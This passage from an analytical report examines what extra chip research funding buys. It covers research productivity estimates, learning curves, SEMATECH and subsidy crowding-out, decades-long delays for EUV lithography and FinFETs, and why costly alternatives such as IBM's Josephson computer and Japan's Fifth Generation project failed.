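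These calculations assume that research caused the progress, but progress also increases research spending, because better chips raise sales and companies set research budgets partly according to sales. Design & Reuse's *Semiconductor R&D To Nudge Higher Through 2024* reports that chip research spending averaged 14.6 percent of sales between 1978 and 2019. Research spending would therefore have grown along with the industry even if much of it had achieved nothing.

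The resulting error could make the table's figures too low or too high. Bloom and colleagues mention that established companies may have shifted towards research that protects their market position. If so, the effort spent on density rose less than 18-fold, and doubling it would yield more than the table shows. But progress in materials or optics elsewhere may have driven some of the gains, in which case extra chip research would yield less.

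Dividing all spending by wages is another simplification. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also compares two growth rates, for AI algorithms, but treats researchers, computing for experiments and computing for running AI models as separate inputs and weights the growth of each by its share of spending. A similar measure for chips would count engineers and machines separately. If the prices of the machines chip researchers need have risen faster than engineers' wages, research effort has grown less than Bloom and colleagues estimate.

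Transistor density is also only loosely connected to AI performance, which also depends on memory and architecture. Higher density no longer necessarily makes computation cheaper. According to TechSpot's *Google manager claims Moore's Law has been dead for 10 years*, TSMC's price for a wafer, the silicon disc from which it cuts chips, doubled between 2014 and 2016 and later reached an estimated $20,000 for the 3-nanometre process. If density and the price of a wafer both double, each transistor costs as much as before. A ten-year lead in density could therefore be worth much less than ten years of improvement in price-performance.

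A nearby physical limit would change the result more drastically, because the formula has no cap on density. If density could rise only 200-fold, like energy efficiency in the earlier example, chips would reach the limit in about 15 years at 35 percent a year, or about nine and a half with the effort doubled, and the lead would again disappear.

No published work seems to extend the productivity series beyond 2014, but growth in density has probably slowed since then. eeNews Europe's *How long has the semiconductor industry got?* describes research that found density had grown linearly rather than exponentially over the preceding decade, with chips gaining a similar number of transistors per unit of area each year. The researchers thought that density might level off after one or two more bursts of growth. If density growth did slow while research effort kept rising at the old rate, research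 productivity must have fallen faster than 6.8 percent a year.

But growth in research effort may have slowed too. World chip sales grew from $139 billion in 2001 to $630.5 billion in 2024, according to SIA (2025), the American industry's trade association. That is also 6.8 percent a year, by coincidence, but before adjusting for rising wages. If research stayed at a constant share of sales and skilled wages rose by an assumed 3 percent a year, effort grew by only about 3.6 percent a year. According to the formula, this would sustain density growth of about 18 percent a year, or a doubling roughly every four years. This estimate is crude, and companies spent more than their historical share of sales on research in most years after 2000. Still, slower growth in research could explain some of the slowdown, in which case more money would help. It would help much less if the cause were a physical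 limit.

It is even less clear how well the formula applies to new kinds of chip. Bloom and colleagues found no sign that new technologies keep research productive as old ones run out of improvements, at least for the American economy as a whole, where research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has not increased. In some fields, though, research productivity rose before it fell. Years of life saved per publication on cancer, for example, rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s and then fell. Optical or other unconventional chips might still be at that early stage, where extra money produces more progress than it does for ordinary silicon, but data that cover only a mature technology cannot show whether they are.

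### Learning by making chips

Another explanation of the industry's progress gives more credit to manufacturing experience and less to research budgets. As a factory turns out more chips, its engineers track down defects, adjust the machines and raise the share of chips that work. In the usual formula, called a learning curve, the cost per chip falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. At 20 percent, a chip that costs $100 after a million units would cost $80 after two million and $64 after four million.

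Over a long period of steady growth, both accounts fit equally well. Total research to date grew at about 6.8 percent a year, and raising it to the power of 5.15 gives 35 percent growth in density. If total production had grown at a hypothetical 50 percent a year, raising it to the power of 0.7 would give the same result. For any constant growth rate, some power will produce the observed growth in density, so a long run of doublings every two years does not show whether research or production was responsible.

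If research drives progress, a laboratory can develop better chips sooner, without waiting for anyone to buy them. If production drives it, the hundreds of billions of dollars now going into data centres are already improving chips, and a purchase commitment like Britain's may do more for a new design than a grant of the same size. New kinds of chip would also start at a large disadvantage, because nobody has made many of them.

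One way to compare the two explanations is to look at years when sales and research spending diverged. Design & Reuse identifies four since 2000 (2000, 2010, 2017 and 2018) in which research fell below its average share of sales, mainly because sales were growing so fast. If production matters more, chips should have improved unusually quickly during and soon after these booms, whereas if research matters more, any improvement should have come only later, once companies had spent the extra revenue on research. The gaps were probably too small and brief to provide much evidence, since a new generation of chips takes several years to develop.

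A better test would use money that companies receive for reasons unrelated to their sales. Researchers could compare companies that narrowly won a research grant with those that narrowly missed one, and do the same for large public orders. If production experience were the main cause of falling costs, orders would lower costs more than grants of the same size.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Production experience seems unlikely to yield a transistor that nobody has designed, and laboratory research seems unlikely to reveal every fault that appears in mass production. Research may largely determine which chips are possible, while experience determines how cheaply a factory can make them.

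### Whether public money adds to private research

A government grant increases total research only if the companies that benefit don't cut their own budgets by the same amount. The closest thing to a test in the chip industry is SEMATECH, the research consortium that 14 American companies formed in 1987 to improve their manufacturing technology. Its budget was about $200 million a year. The Defense Department paid just under half, and each member contributed 1 percent of its chip sales, up to a maximum of $15 million. SEMATECH did not design or sell chips, and members could do as much of their own research as they liked.

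Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, give two reasons why companies might join Sematech, the American chip research consortium. They might want to commit one another to research that benefits the whole industry but that none of them would pay for alone, in which case members' total research spending should rise. Or they might want to share work that each was already doing separately, and then their spending should fall. Irwin and Klenow compared members with non-members among 71 American companies, using data from 1970 to 1993 and controlling for each company's usual level of research, age and previous year's research, as well as industry conditions.

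Members spent less on research than the comparison predicted, by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales, even counting their contributions to SEMATECH. Taking 1.4 percent as typical, Irwin and Klenow calculated that members spent $2.2 billion in 1991 instead of $2.5 billion. That $300 million reduction equaled 9 percent of the industry's research spending and about three times the government's contribution.

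Lower spending may not have slowed progress. If 14 companies had each been testing the same machine, one shared test could have taught the industry as much for less money. In terms of the formula, SEMATECH would have reduced duplication. Intel, which contributed about $17 million a year, reportedly believed that SEMATECH had saved it $200 million to $300 million through better production. But Irwin and Klenow's estimates of the effect on productivity were too imprecise to show whether members improved their technology faster.

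The finding on spending is shaky. Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the results. One calculation had shown a reduction in research spending of about 1 percent of sales. When they repeated it, they got almost zero, although a version that gave larger companies more weight matched the original result. They also found that only 38 of the 71 companies manufactured integrated circuits. They added 46 companies and five more years of data, but the estimates stayed imprecise and depended on which companies and years they included. They concluded that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

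Flamm and Wang also disagree with Irwin and Klenow about how to interpret a reduction in spending. Irwin and Klenow argue that companies have every reason to share work without a subsidy, so savings from sharing don't justify public money. Flamm and Wang reply that sharing can also lead to new research. In their example, two companies must each complete the same three preliminary projects before starting their own product. If they split the cost of the preliminary work, products that were not worth developing before may become profitable. SEMATECH's members kept paying for it after public funding ended in 1996, and paid more than before. They evidently found the consortium useful, but we can't infer from this whether they would have founded it without the government.

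Evidence on ordinary research grants, most of it from around 2000, is also mixed. Some young American technology companies reduced their own research after winning federal small-business awards. In a sample of Spanish companies, public money completely replaced private money in about 30 percent of cases. Norwegian high-technology companies showed little sign of replacing their own spending with subsidies. None of these samples consisted of chipmakers, and today's chip companies have far larger research budgets, so the results are only a rough guide.

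The size of the public contribution also limits the gain. If the world's chip companies spent 14.6 percent of sales on research in 2024, they spent about $92 billion. The $11 billion that Congress set aside for CHIPS research, spread over five years, would add $2.2 billion a year, or 2.4 percent. If Congress renewed the funding indefinitely and companies did not cut their own research, transistor density would eventually be about four months ahead of trend, on Bloom and colleagues' main estimate. If half of the money replaced private research, the lead would be about two months. These figures assume that a public dollar buys the same kind of progress as a private one. A grant for a promising line of research that companies had neglected could be worth far more, but estimates based on the industry's average spending cannot be used to predict how much.

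## How long successful chip research took to reach use

A new transistor or printing method can take decades to get from its first demonstration to a product. Money spent on one today might therefore do nothing for the AI systems of 2030 but a great deal for those of 2050. The calculations so far leave out this delay and count research as improving chips in the year it was funded.

The table gives three dates for several technologies behind today's AI chips. The date of dominant use is always a matter of judgement, and the last row covers a service for making test chips rather than a kind of chip.

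| Technology | First demonstration | First commercial product | Dominant use | Main funders and known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | 1985 | 2019 | About 2021, for the most advanced chips | NTT, US Department of Energy, Intel and partners, ASML and its customers; over $20bn by 2014 on some estimates |
| FinFET transistor | 1989 | 2011–12 | About 2015 | Hitachi, DARPA, chip companies; total unknown |
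| General computing on graphics processors | 2004 (isolated experiments earlier) | 2006–07 | About 2014, for training neural networks | DARPA, Nvidia and other chip companies; total unknown |
| Systolic array | 1978 on paper, mid-1980s as a full machine | About 1990; Google's TPU in service 2015 | Late 2010s, within Google | DARPA, Intel, Google; total unknown |
| Shared fabrication of test chips | 1979 | 1981 | 1980s, among American universities | DARPA; total unknown |

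### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, called a resist, on a silicon wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines can print finer detail than the best machines before them because they use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres instead of 193.

Hiroo Kinoshita, then at the Japanese telephone company NTT, printed his first pattern using extreme ultraviolet lithography in 1985. Kinoshita (2005), in *History of extreme ultraviolet lithography*, recalls that when he reported it a year later, people tended to regard it as "a big fish story". According to VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, Bell Labs proposed related work to the US government in 1986, and the reviewers replied that silicon chips would never need features as small as 100 nanometres. Chipmakers were mass-producing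 chips with such features less than twenty years later.

The Department of Energy paid for EUV research at its national laboratories from about 1993, but budget cuts ended the programme a few years later. Intel stepped in to keep the researchers together and then set up a consortium, EUV LLC, with other chipmakers. In *Government-Industry Partnership To Develop Advanced Lithography Technology* (1997), Intel announced $250 million of private money over three years and said it hoped EUV would reach factories "early next decade". The consortium later aimed to have a machine on a factory floor in 2004. It built a working prototype that chipmakers could not have used for production.

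The main problem was making the light source bright enough. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirror coatings reflect only about 70 percent of the light, so less than 3 percent would be left after ten reflections. A dim source means a long exposure for each wafer, and a machine that costs over $100 million has to print more than a hundred wafers an hour to be worth buying.

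In 2005, Kinoshita put the power of available EUV light sources at about 10 watts and the power needed to process 100 wafers an hour at 115 watts. At the time, the industry's roadmap scheduled EUV to enter production in 2009. The requirement later rose to 250 watts, for 125 wafers an hour. Kinoshita had calculated that a sufficiently sensitive resist would reduce the required power to about 30 watts, but Naulleau (2019), in *EUV Lithography*, reports that in the year production began, specialists still considered resists the field's most significant challenge.

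The source that eventually worked fires a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. A first pulse flattens each droplet, and a second turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. The source produced about 25 watts in 2012 and 250 in 2017, according to EE Times' *ASML Claims Major EUV Milestone*. In the same article, an ASML manager who had worked at Cymer, which developed the source, said the expected date for reaching 250 watts had kept slipping.

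Chipmakers also needed time to learn how to use the machines. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), ASML's own history, dates the first pre-production machine to 2010, the first production machine to 2013 and the first phones with EUV-made chips to 2019. In between, chipmakers had to adapt their masks (the plates that carry the pattern), resists and design software, and a change in one often required changes in the others. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, had predicted volume production for 2006. In 2019 he told a workshop that it was 13 years late.

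Chips kept improving during those 13 years because engineers found ways to print smaller features with 193-nanometre light, first by putting water between the lens and the wafer and then by exposing the same layer several times. VerWey found that this success made EUV less urgent in the early 2000s. But ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre chip takes 34 lithography steps with the older light and nine with EUV. The delay probably set AI developers back by much less than 13 years, because the older method became expensive only gradually.

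### The FinFET transistor

A transistor has a channel that carries current and a gate that turns the current on and off. In the flat transistors that the industry used for fifty years, the gate lay on top of the channel. As engineers shortened the channel, the gate lost control over the current, and some leaked through even when the transistor was off. In a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright ridge, or fin, and the gate covers it on three sides.

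Leakage was already raising chips' power use before the FinFET arrived. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Origins of Intel's New Transistor, and Its Future* (2011), the Berkeley engineer Chenming Hu, who helped invent the FinFET, explained that chipmakers used to lower the voltage as transistors shrank, from 2.5 volts at 250 nanometres to 1.3 volts at 130. They had to stop because at low voltages a leaky transistor is hard to tell apart from one that is on. At 45 nanometres they still used 0.9 volts, twice what the old trend implied. Power rises with the square of the voltage, so this alone made chips use four times as much power as they otherwise would have. EEJournal (2011) reported Intel's claim that its version of the FinFET, introduced at 22 nanometres, was up to 37 percent faster at low voltage than its previous transistors, or matched their speed using less than half the power.

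Researchers at Hitachi in Japan had demonstrated such a device in 1989, according to the IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers. The work that brought it to the industry's attention began in 1996, when DARPA asked for ideas for transistors smaller than 25 nanometres. The industry was then making them at 250 nanometres, and the general view was that they would not work below 100. Hu wrote most of Berkeley's proposal, which won a contract in 1997, and a team of three professors and 11 students and visiting researchers reported a working device in 1999. Intel, IBM and other chip companies then helped to pay for further work, according to *Radical new Intel transistor based on UC Berkeley's FinFET* (Rhodes, 2011).

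When people at Intel asked Hu in 2000 how long it would take to reach production, he said about ten years. Intel announced its product in May 2011. His estimate was close because the date depended mainly on when flat transistors would stop working, which he expected below 25 nanometres. The industry took seven process generations to get from 250 nanometres to 22. At the usual two years each, that is 14 years, the same as the time between Berkeley's contract and Intel's announcement.

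FinFETs were also difficult to manufacture. A chip with a billion of them needs fins of nearly identical height and width, and Intel's first fins were only 8 nanometres wide, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. Hu thought redesigning circuits to suit the new transistor was probably harder, and that Intel had an advantage because it employed both the circuit designers and the process engineers. TSMC, which makes chips to other companies' designs, stayed with flat transistors at 22 nanometres. TSMC and Samsung both adopted FinFETs at 16 nanometres, and FinFETs became the standard transistor for processors, according to the museum's *Early 2010s*.

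### Graphics processors and systolic arrays

A graphics processor works out the colours of millions of pixels by doing the same arithmetic on all of them at once. In the early 2000s, manufacturers began to let programmers write short programs to control how the colours were calculated, and some researchers tried using the chips for other calculations. This was awkward because they had to set up each calculation as a drawing task, with the data supplied as one picture and the answer produced as another.

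Ian Buck and colleagues at Stanford dealt with this by writing Brook, a programming language they presented in 2004. A scientist could describe a calculation in something close to ordinary code, and Brook translated it into graphics commands. On the five applications they tried, Brook programs ran up to seven times as fast as code on an ordinary processor. DARPA and several chip companies supported the work.

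Buck joined Nvidia the same year, and in November 2006 the company announced CUDA, its own system for running general programs on graphics chips. The first chip to support it also had small shared memories where neighbouring computing units could keep data. These memories mattered for AI because they reduced the time spent waiting for data when multiplying matrices. Another Stanford study from 2004 had found that this waiting made most graphics chips no faster at the task than a good ordinary processor.

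Nvidia at first sold CUDA mainly to scientists and engineers. *Where will machine learning go after transformers on GPU?*, a post on the personal blog Single Lunch, dates the first attempts to train neural networks on GPUs to around 2004, but few people paid much attention to them until 2012. That year AlexNet, a neural network trained in under a week on two Nvidia gaming cards, won a leading image-recognition contest. Its error rate was about 15 percent, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. Within a few years, GPUs were the normal way to train neural networks.

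AI research took about six years to make full use of a product that anyone could buy. The chips got faster in the meantime, paid for mostly by people who played video games, and the blog argues that this made the breakthrough inevitable. But AlexNet also needed more than a million labelled photographs, which researchers had begun to collect only a few years earlier, and most of the field doubted that large neural networks were worth pursuing. More money for chip research would have done little to supply the photographs or change researchers' minds.

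Systolic arrays took much longer to reach use. H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson of Carnegie Mellon University described them in 1978 as a way to multiply matrices without constantly fetching data from memory. In one common version, the chip has a grid of small units, each holding one weight. Input numbers enter at the left and move one unit to the right with each clock tick. Each unit multiplies the number passing through by its weight, adds the result to a sum arriving from above and passes the new sum down. The finished sums come out at the bottom.

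A systolic array saves a lot of memory traffic because it uses each number many times. Google's first TPU has a grid of 256 by 256 units. At every tick it takes in 256 numbers and performs 65,536 multiplications, so it uses each number 256 times before discarding it. At 700 million ticks a second, this comes to 92 trillion operations a second, counting the additions. These are operations on 8-bit whole numbers, so they don't count as FLOP. A systolic array also needs very little control circuitry. In Google's second TPU, control takes up about 2 percent of the chip, compared with 30 percent of a typical server processor core.

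DARPA funded a systolic machine called Warp at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, and Intel sold a successor, iWarp, from about 1990. It found few customers because hardly anyone needed to multiply matrices on a scale that justified a special machine, and ordinary processors were getting about 50 percent faster every year. If a company took three years to build a special chip five times as fast as the processors available when it started, ordinary processors would have become 3.4 times as fast in the meantime. The chip's advantage would have shrunk to about 1.5 times, and customers would have had to rewrite their software to get it.

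By 2013, ordinary processors were improving much more slowly, and Google's engineers had calculated that if people used voice search for just three minutes a day, the company might have to double the computing capacity of its data centres. So they designed, built and installed a specialised chip, the TPU, in 15 months, using a manufacturing process that was already several years old. They reported in 2017 that it ran Google's neural networks 15 to 30 times as fast as server processors and GPUs of the same period.

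### DARPA's shared fabrication service

In the 1970s, a university group could not easily test an idea for a chip, because it needed a company willing to make the chip and a designer who knew the details of that company's process. Carver Mead of Caltech and Lynn Conway of Xerox developed simplified design rules that worked for many factories, so a student could design a chip without knowing how to manufacture one. DARPA supported this approach through its programme on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), the technique of putting very many transistors on one chip.

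In 1979, Conway's group collected 82 designs from universities and other research groups, put them on shared wafers and returned packaged chips 29 days after the design deadline. DARPA turned this into a regular service, called MOSIS, in 1981. Masks and factory time make up most of the cost of a small batch, and sharing splits that cost among all the users. If a hypothetical run cost $100,000, each of 82 users would pay about $1,200.

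Some of the chip designs that DARPA supported became products quickly. In 1980, Berkeley began work on RISC, a processor with a small set of simple instructions, and it had a working chip in 1982. Companies were selling RISC processors by 1986. At Stanford, James Clark designed a chip for three-dimensional graphics, and in 1982 he founded Silicon Graphics to sell computers based on it.

MOSIS shortened the path from a finished design to a test chip for hundreds of ideas at once, but not the later steps, such as writing software and finding customers. It also relied on the factories' standard processes, so it was little use to anyone with a new kind of transistor. Natcast's cancelled facility in Arizona would have filled part of this gap.

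### Design time and waiting time

These cases suggest that a new architecture reaches use within a few years of a company deciding to build the chip, while a new device or manufacturing process takes decades. Counted from Kung and Leiserson's paper, though, the TPU took 37 years, longer than EUV.

| Technology | Years from first demonstration or idea to product | Years from decision to build to product | Main cause of the wait |
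|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 34 | 18, from ASML's decision in 2001 to build a prototype | Engineering, after an early period with little demand |
| FinFET | 22, or 12 from Berkeley's device | Unknown | Flat transistors still worked |
| GPU computing | 2–3 | 2–3, then about 6 more until AlexNet | No large AI market |
| Systolic array | 12 to iWarp, 37 to the TPU | 2, for the TPU | No large need for matrix arithmetic |

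Money affects the two kinds of delay differently. More engineers and test equipment may help when a technology is late because engineers can't yet make it work. If it works but nobody needs it, a research grant mostly produces an unused invention, and a large customer would help more. Demand can also appear for reasons unrelated to chip research, as it did when neural networks began to work well.

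Demand for AI chips is no longer scarce, so a chip that ran present models at half the cost would find buyers at once if it could use existing software. New chips should therefore avoid much of the wait that held up systolic arrays. Two or three years is a reasonable guess for how long a new digital architecture would take to reach use if an existing factory can make it. This guess is based on Google and Nvidia, which both had experienced engineers and plenty of money, so a start-up might well take longer.

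Strong demand does less to speed up a new device. The industry's mid-1990s roadmap called for a new kind of lithography by 2005, and EUV came into use 14 years after that, although the success of the older method had reduced some of the pressure. A new transistor or memory device that worked in a laboratory today would reach the market in 2038 if it took as long as the FinFET did after Berkeley's demonstration, and in 2060 if it took the full time EUV did. Two cases can't establish a typical delay, but neither gives much reason to expect that research on new devices begun now will raise the attainable ceiling before the late 2030s.

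Some new hardware falls between these categories. An optical processor, for example, may compute in an unfamiliar way but use components that factories already make for telecommunications. Its developers would have fewer manufacturing problems than the developers of EUV had, but more than Google had with the TPU.

### Whether more money shortened the wait

EUV offers the best evidence, because the power of its light source was recorded before and after a large increase in funding. *ASML redefines EUV productivity roadmap* (2011), an October report on the trade site optics.org, attributed EUV's delay to under-investment in the source. The next year, ASML's three largest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, agreed to contribute €1.38 billion to its research over five years. ASML also agreed to buy Cymer for €1.95 billion and said the purpose was to speed up EUV (ASML, 2012).

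The three customers contributed €1.38 billion in new money to ASML's research, less than some accounts suggest. ASML listed this money separately from the 23 percent of its shares that it sold them. Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026) describes the share sale as a way to keep the research going, but when TSMC joined the scheme, ASML (2012) announced that it would return all the cash from the share sales to its other shareholders. The €1.38 billion came to €276 million a year, roughly a quarter of what ASML was spending on research by 2015. Some of it was for machines to handle larger wafers, which the industry later gave up on.

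Between 2005 and 2012, source power rose from about 10 watts to 25, or 14 percent a year. Over the next five years it rose from 25 to 250, or 58 percent a year. If it had kept growing at 14 percent a year, it would have reached 250 watts around 2030 instead of 2017.

Not all of those 12 or 13 years can be credited to the money. The first growth rate is uncertain because the early figure comes from experimental sources and the later ones from sources for production machines. TSMC's engineers also worked on the machines with ASML's, partly because Apple wanted better chips. And growth slowed again later, even though ASML's research budget had roughly quadrupled since 2015. ASML's *Our business strategy* reports a demonstration of 1,000 watts in April 2025, which implies growth of 19 percent a year since 2017. However, the research budget covers all of ASML's machines, and the company no longer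 needed a brighter source to make EUV usable. The money of 2012 probably saved some years, perhaps several, because it went to a known bottleneck while customers were waiting.

Intel's rescue of the laboratory programme in the 1990s may also have saved time, because it kept together more than a hundred researchers who would otherwise have had to find other work. It cost little compared with what followed. According to Works in Progress, the EUV LLC consortium invested over $270 million in six years, a little over 1 percent of the more than $20 billion that, by some estimates, the industry had spent on EUV by 2014. A government that pays for the first demonstration of a new manufacturing technology should therefore expect that someone will have to spend many times as much before the technology affects any chips.

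Decisions about who could take part mattered too. The US government would not let EUV LLC license its technology to Japanese lithography companies, which led the market at the time. VerWey quotes the consortium's former head, who wrote that the failure to foresee this had prevented strong competition in EUV. It is impossible to know whether a Japanese competitor would have brought the technology to market sooner, but letting one in would have required no extra research money from the government.

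Doubling DARPA's contract with Berkeley would probably not have made Intel adopt the FinFET sooner, while its existing transistor still worked. The contract helped ensure that a replacement was ready when the old design failed. Mark Bohr, a senior Intel engineer, said in 2011 that the Berkeley work, earlier publications and Intel's own research had all increased confidence that transistors of this type would be the next step. Bohr's account isn't enough to tell whether Intel, without DARPA's funding, would have been a few years late or would have managed with Hitachi's results and its own.

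There was less time to save in the architecture cases. CUDA followed Brook by only two or three years, and Google built the TPU in 15 months. More research money could have produced more designs to choose from, which is roughly what MOSIS did, but it could hardly have made these two projects much faster.

### The bias in studying successes

All of these technologies succeeded, but people choosing among research projects at the time could not know that they would. In 1997, the SEMATECH consortium ranked EUV fourth among the candidates for the next generation of lithography, behind methods that used X-rays, electrons and ions. None of those three became the standard way to make chips. Someone who wanted to be sure of having EUV in 2019 would have had to fund at least four technologies, so the cost of one success includes the money spent on the other three.

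The same is true within Berkeley's DARPA proposal, which contained two transistors, the FinFET and a flat one built on an extremely thin film of silicon. From 2002, the industry's roadmap listed both as likely successors to the ordinary transistor. No supplier could make a thin enough film until about 2009, and the FinFET became the mainstream choice. If the film had been available earlier, the industry might have chosen the flat transistor instead.

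Looking only at successes also makes research seem faster than it is. A technology first demonstrated in 2010 can appear in a table like the one above only if it reached the market within 16 years. One that takes as long as EUV did won't appear until 2044, and until then it looks the same as one that will never work.

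## Why well-funded alternatives to mainstream chips failed

Companies and governments have spent hundreds of millions of dollars at a time on hardware meant to replace mainstream chips. Most of it worked, at least in part, but it arrived too late, cost too much or had too little useful software.

| Programme | Years | Known cost | Technical result | Main reason it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's Josephson computer | 1964–83 | About $250m in 2016 money | Test system ran, but without fast memory | Silicon kept improving |
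| Japan's Fifth Generation project | 1982–93 | ¥54bn ($417m) | Reached its planned speed | Few useful applications |
| Strategic Computing, machine-building part | 1983–93 | $85m for 1985–87 | Several working parallel computers | Hard to program, few commercial buyers |
| Cray-3 (gallium arsenide) | 1980s–95 | Reportedly about $300m | One machine installed | Late, with silicon rivals already on sale |
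| 3D XPoint memory | 2015–22, from announcement | Unknown | Products on sale | Too expensive for a small market |

### IBM's superconducting computer

A Josephson junction consists of two superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance when very cold, separated by a very thin insulator. The junction has no voltage across it until the current passes a certain level, when it switches almost instantly to a small voltage. These two states can stand for 0 and 1. IBM's Juri Matisoo began building circuits from these junctions in 1964. By the late 1970s, IBM had chains of gates in which each gate took 13 trillionths of a second, a speed that ordinary silicon reached about 25 years later.

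*Between research and development* (Mody, 2016) puts the size of IBM's Josephson chip project in the early 1980s at about 125 people and $20 million a year. The National Security Agency, which wanted faster machines for breaking Soviet codes, paid about a quarter of that. In 1980 IBM asked the physicist Emerson Pugh to forecast how Josephson and silicon chips would compare over the next 15 years. His committee estimated that a Josephson chip might one day be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip that used the same power. Twelve of the 15 members of a task force then voted to cancel the project, but IBM's research director gave a new manager, Joseph Logue, two years to make the technology work.

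*Superconductivity at IBM*, by the IBM engineers Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen (2012), reports that a small test system for the company's superconducting computer completed a cycle of operations in 3.7 billionths of a second, close to its target. But the fast memory was not ready, so the team used a length of wire to imitate the delay of fetching data. IBM never got the memory to work reliably. The memory stored each bit as a current circling in a superconducting loop, and the loops were hard to shrink because physics sets a minimum for the magnetic flux they can hold. The logic was also limited, because every gate had to reset at the end of each cycle, and gates failed to reset more often as the clock ran faster. By 1983 IBM expected only about a threefold lead over silicon at launch and a smaller one later, and it cancelled the project that September.

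More money would have helped with some of these problems. Critics had long said that nobody could make the insulating layers uniform enough for a computer, but IBM's development line had met most of its uniformity targets by mid-1983. However, laboratories in Japan continued the work through the 1980s and reached the same conclusion as IBM. Gallagher and colleagues wrote in 2012 that fast Josephson memory was still unsolved. Logue blamed bad management and said many of the project's 50 PhDs cared more about their own publications. Most of the veterans Mody interviewed disagreed, though they admitted that basic decisions, such as whether to use lead or niobium, had stayed open too long.

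Silicon also had far more funding. World chip sales exceeded $10 billion in 1980, and if companies spent their historical average of 14.6 percent of sales on research, they spent at least 70 times IBM's Josephson budget. Revenue from each generation of silicon chips funded the next, while the Josephson project had no sales.

The project left about 90 patents and a method that laboratories still use to make sensitive magnetic detectors. The people who worked on it may have been more valuable to IBM. One of them, Carl Anderson, later helped move the company's computers to the type of transistor used in CMOS, and Mody credits that move with helping to save IBM from bankruptcy.

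### Two bets on symbolic AI

Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American programme launched in response both built computers for symbolic AI, which people now rarely use. In symbolic AI, a programmer gives the machine facts, such as "Anna is Ben's mother" and "Ben is Carl's father", and rules, such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent". The machine looks for a chain of rules that answers a question. Each use of a rule is one logical inference.

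In 1982 the Japanese trade ministry set up an institute, ICOT, to build computers that would do this very fast, with many processors working in parallel. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the investment as ¥54.15 billion and the staff as around 100 young engineers. The largest machine had 512 processors. ICOT reported that one theorem-proving program ran 220 times as fast on 256 processors, a very good result for parallel computing.

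Outside experts disagreed about the project. Wolfgang Bibel, a German specialist in automated reasoning, called it an "outstanding success". His *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) judged it mainly on its technical achievements, and he wrote that he had shared its vision of logic since 1979. An American evaluation, *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993), focused more on who used the results. The hardware and software together had reached the planned speed of 150 million inferences a second. But according to Feigenbaum and Shrobe, ICOT's applications never got past demonstrations, and Japanese computer makers lost interest, partly because the project relied on a programming language that few of their customers used. Edward Feigenbaum had been one of the most vocal Americans warning that the project might succeed, so he had no obvious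 reason to play down its results.

ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* had claimed that simply extending conventional computers could not have produced the new technology. Yet as soon as the project ended, ICOT began a two-year effort to move its software to ordinary Unix computers. The software and the trained engineers were useful without the special processors.

Fear of the Japanese project helped DARPA win money for its Strategic Computing programme, which aimed at machine intelligence and cost $1.0 billion between 1983 and 1993. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, puts the budget for building new computers at about $85 million for fiscal years 1985 to 1987. By mid-1986 this part of the programme had 23 projects.

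DARPA's manager, Stephen Squires, kept the cost of failure low by funding projects in stages. He gave a little money to new concepts, more to small prototypes, and the most to machines nearly ready for manufacture. He usually ended projects that had made no significant progress in two years. For example, the company BBN wanted to build Monarch, a computer that would connect thousands of processors to a shared memory. The design needed smaller circuitry than DARPA's fabrication service could then make, and the service was years late in offering it. BBN also raised the cost by adding features. The project, originally estimated at $4.8 million, ended in 1989.

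The programme's best-known machine was the Connection Machine, built by the start-up Thinking Machines. It had about 65,000 very simple processors that all carried out the same instruction at once on different data. The first prototype was ready ahead of schedule in 1985, and in March 1991 the company claimed a world speed record of 5.2 billion FLOP/s for an improved model. The company sold about 150 machines. *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that 90 percent of the company's computers went to federal agencies or defence contractors.

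Other customers had trouble using so many processors. If a tenth of a program has to run one step after another, no number of processors can make it more than ten times as fast, and much of symbolic AI consisted of such steps. In 1993, the US government's auditors criticised DARPA for emphasising hardware too much while the software was still too primitive. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy the next year. One of the programme's research groups, at Carnegie Mellon University, eventually controlled its self-driving vehicle with a laptop unconnected to the programme.

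Issues in Science and Technology warns against calling the programme a failure, since its goals kept changing and complex technologies take a long time to mature. One of its ideas, applying one instruction to many pieces of data at once, has done very well since. GPUs also work this way, but they had a market in video games and, later, in neural networks.

### Gallium arsenide, X-rays and 3D XPoint

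Electrons move several times faster in gallium arsenide than in silicon, so engineers expected it to make faster chips. It also withstands radiation better, which was the official reason for DARPA's interest. But according to Issues in Science and Technology, the Pentagon had already assigned silicon research to another programme, and most observers thought DARPA chose gallium arsenide because it was not allowed to work on silicon.

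Seymour Cray, the leading designer of supercomputers, chose gallium arsenide chips for his Cray-3. The machine was supposed to run at about twice the clock speed of his silicon Cray-2 of 1985. But gallium arsenide is brittle, and it doesn't grow a good insulating oxide as silicon does, so complex chips are harder to make. The Cray-3's first customer cancelled its order in 1991, when silicon supercomputers with more processors were available. Cray's company installed one machine, at a weather and climate laboratory in 1993, and went bankrupt in 1995. Gallium arsenide succeeded commercially in lasers and in the radio amplifiers of mobile phones, where silicon was a weaker competitor.

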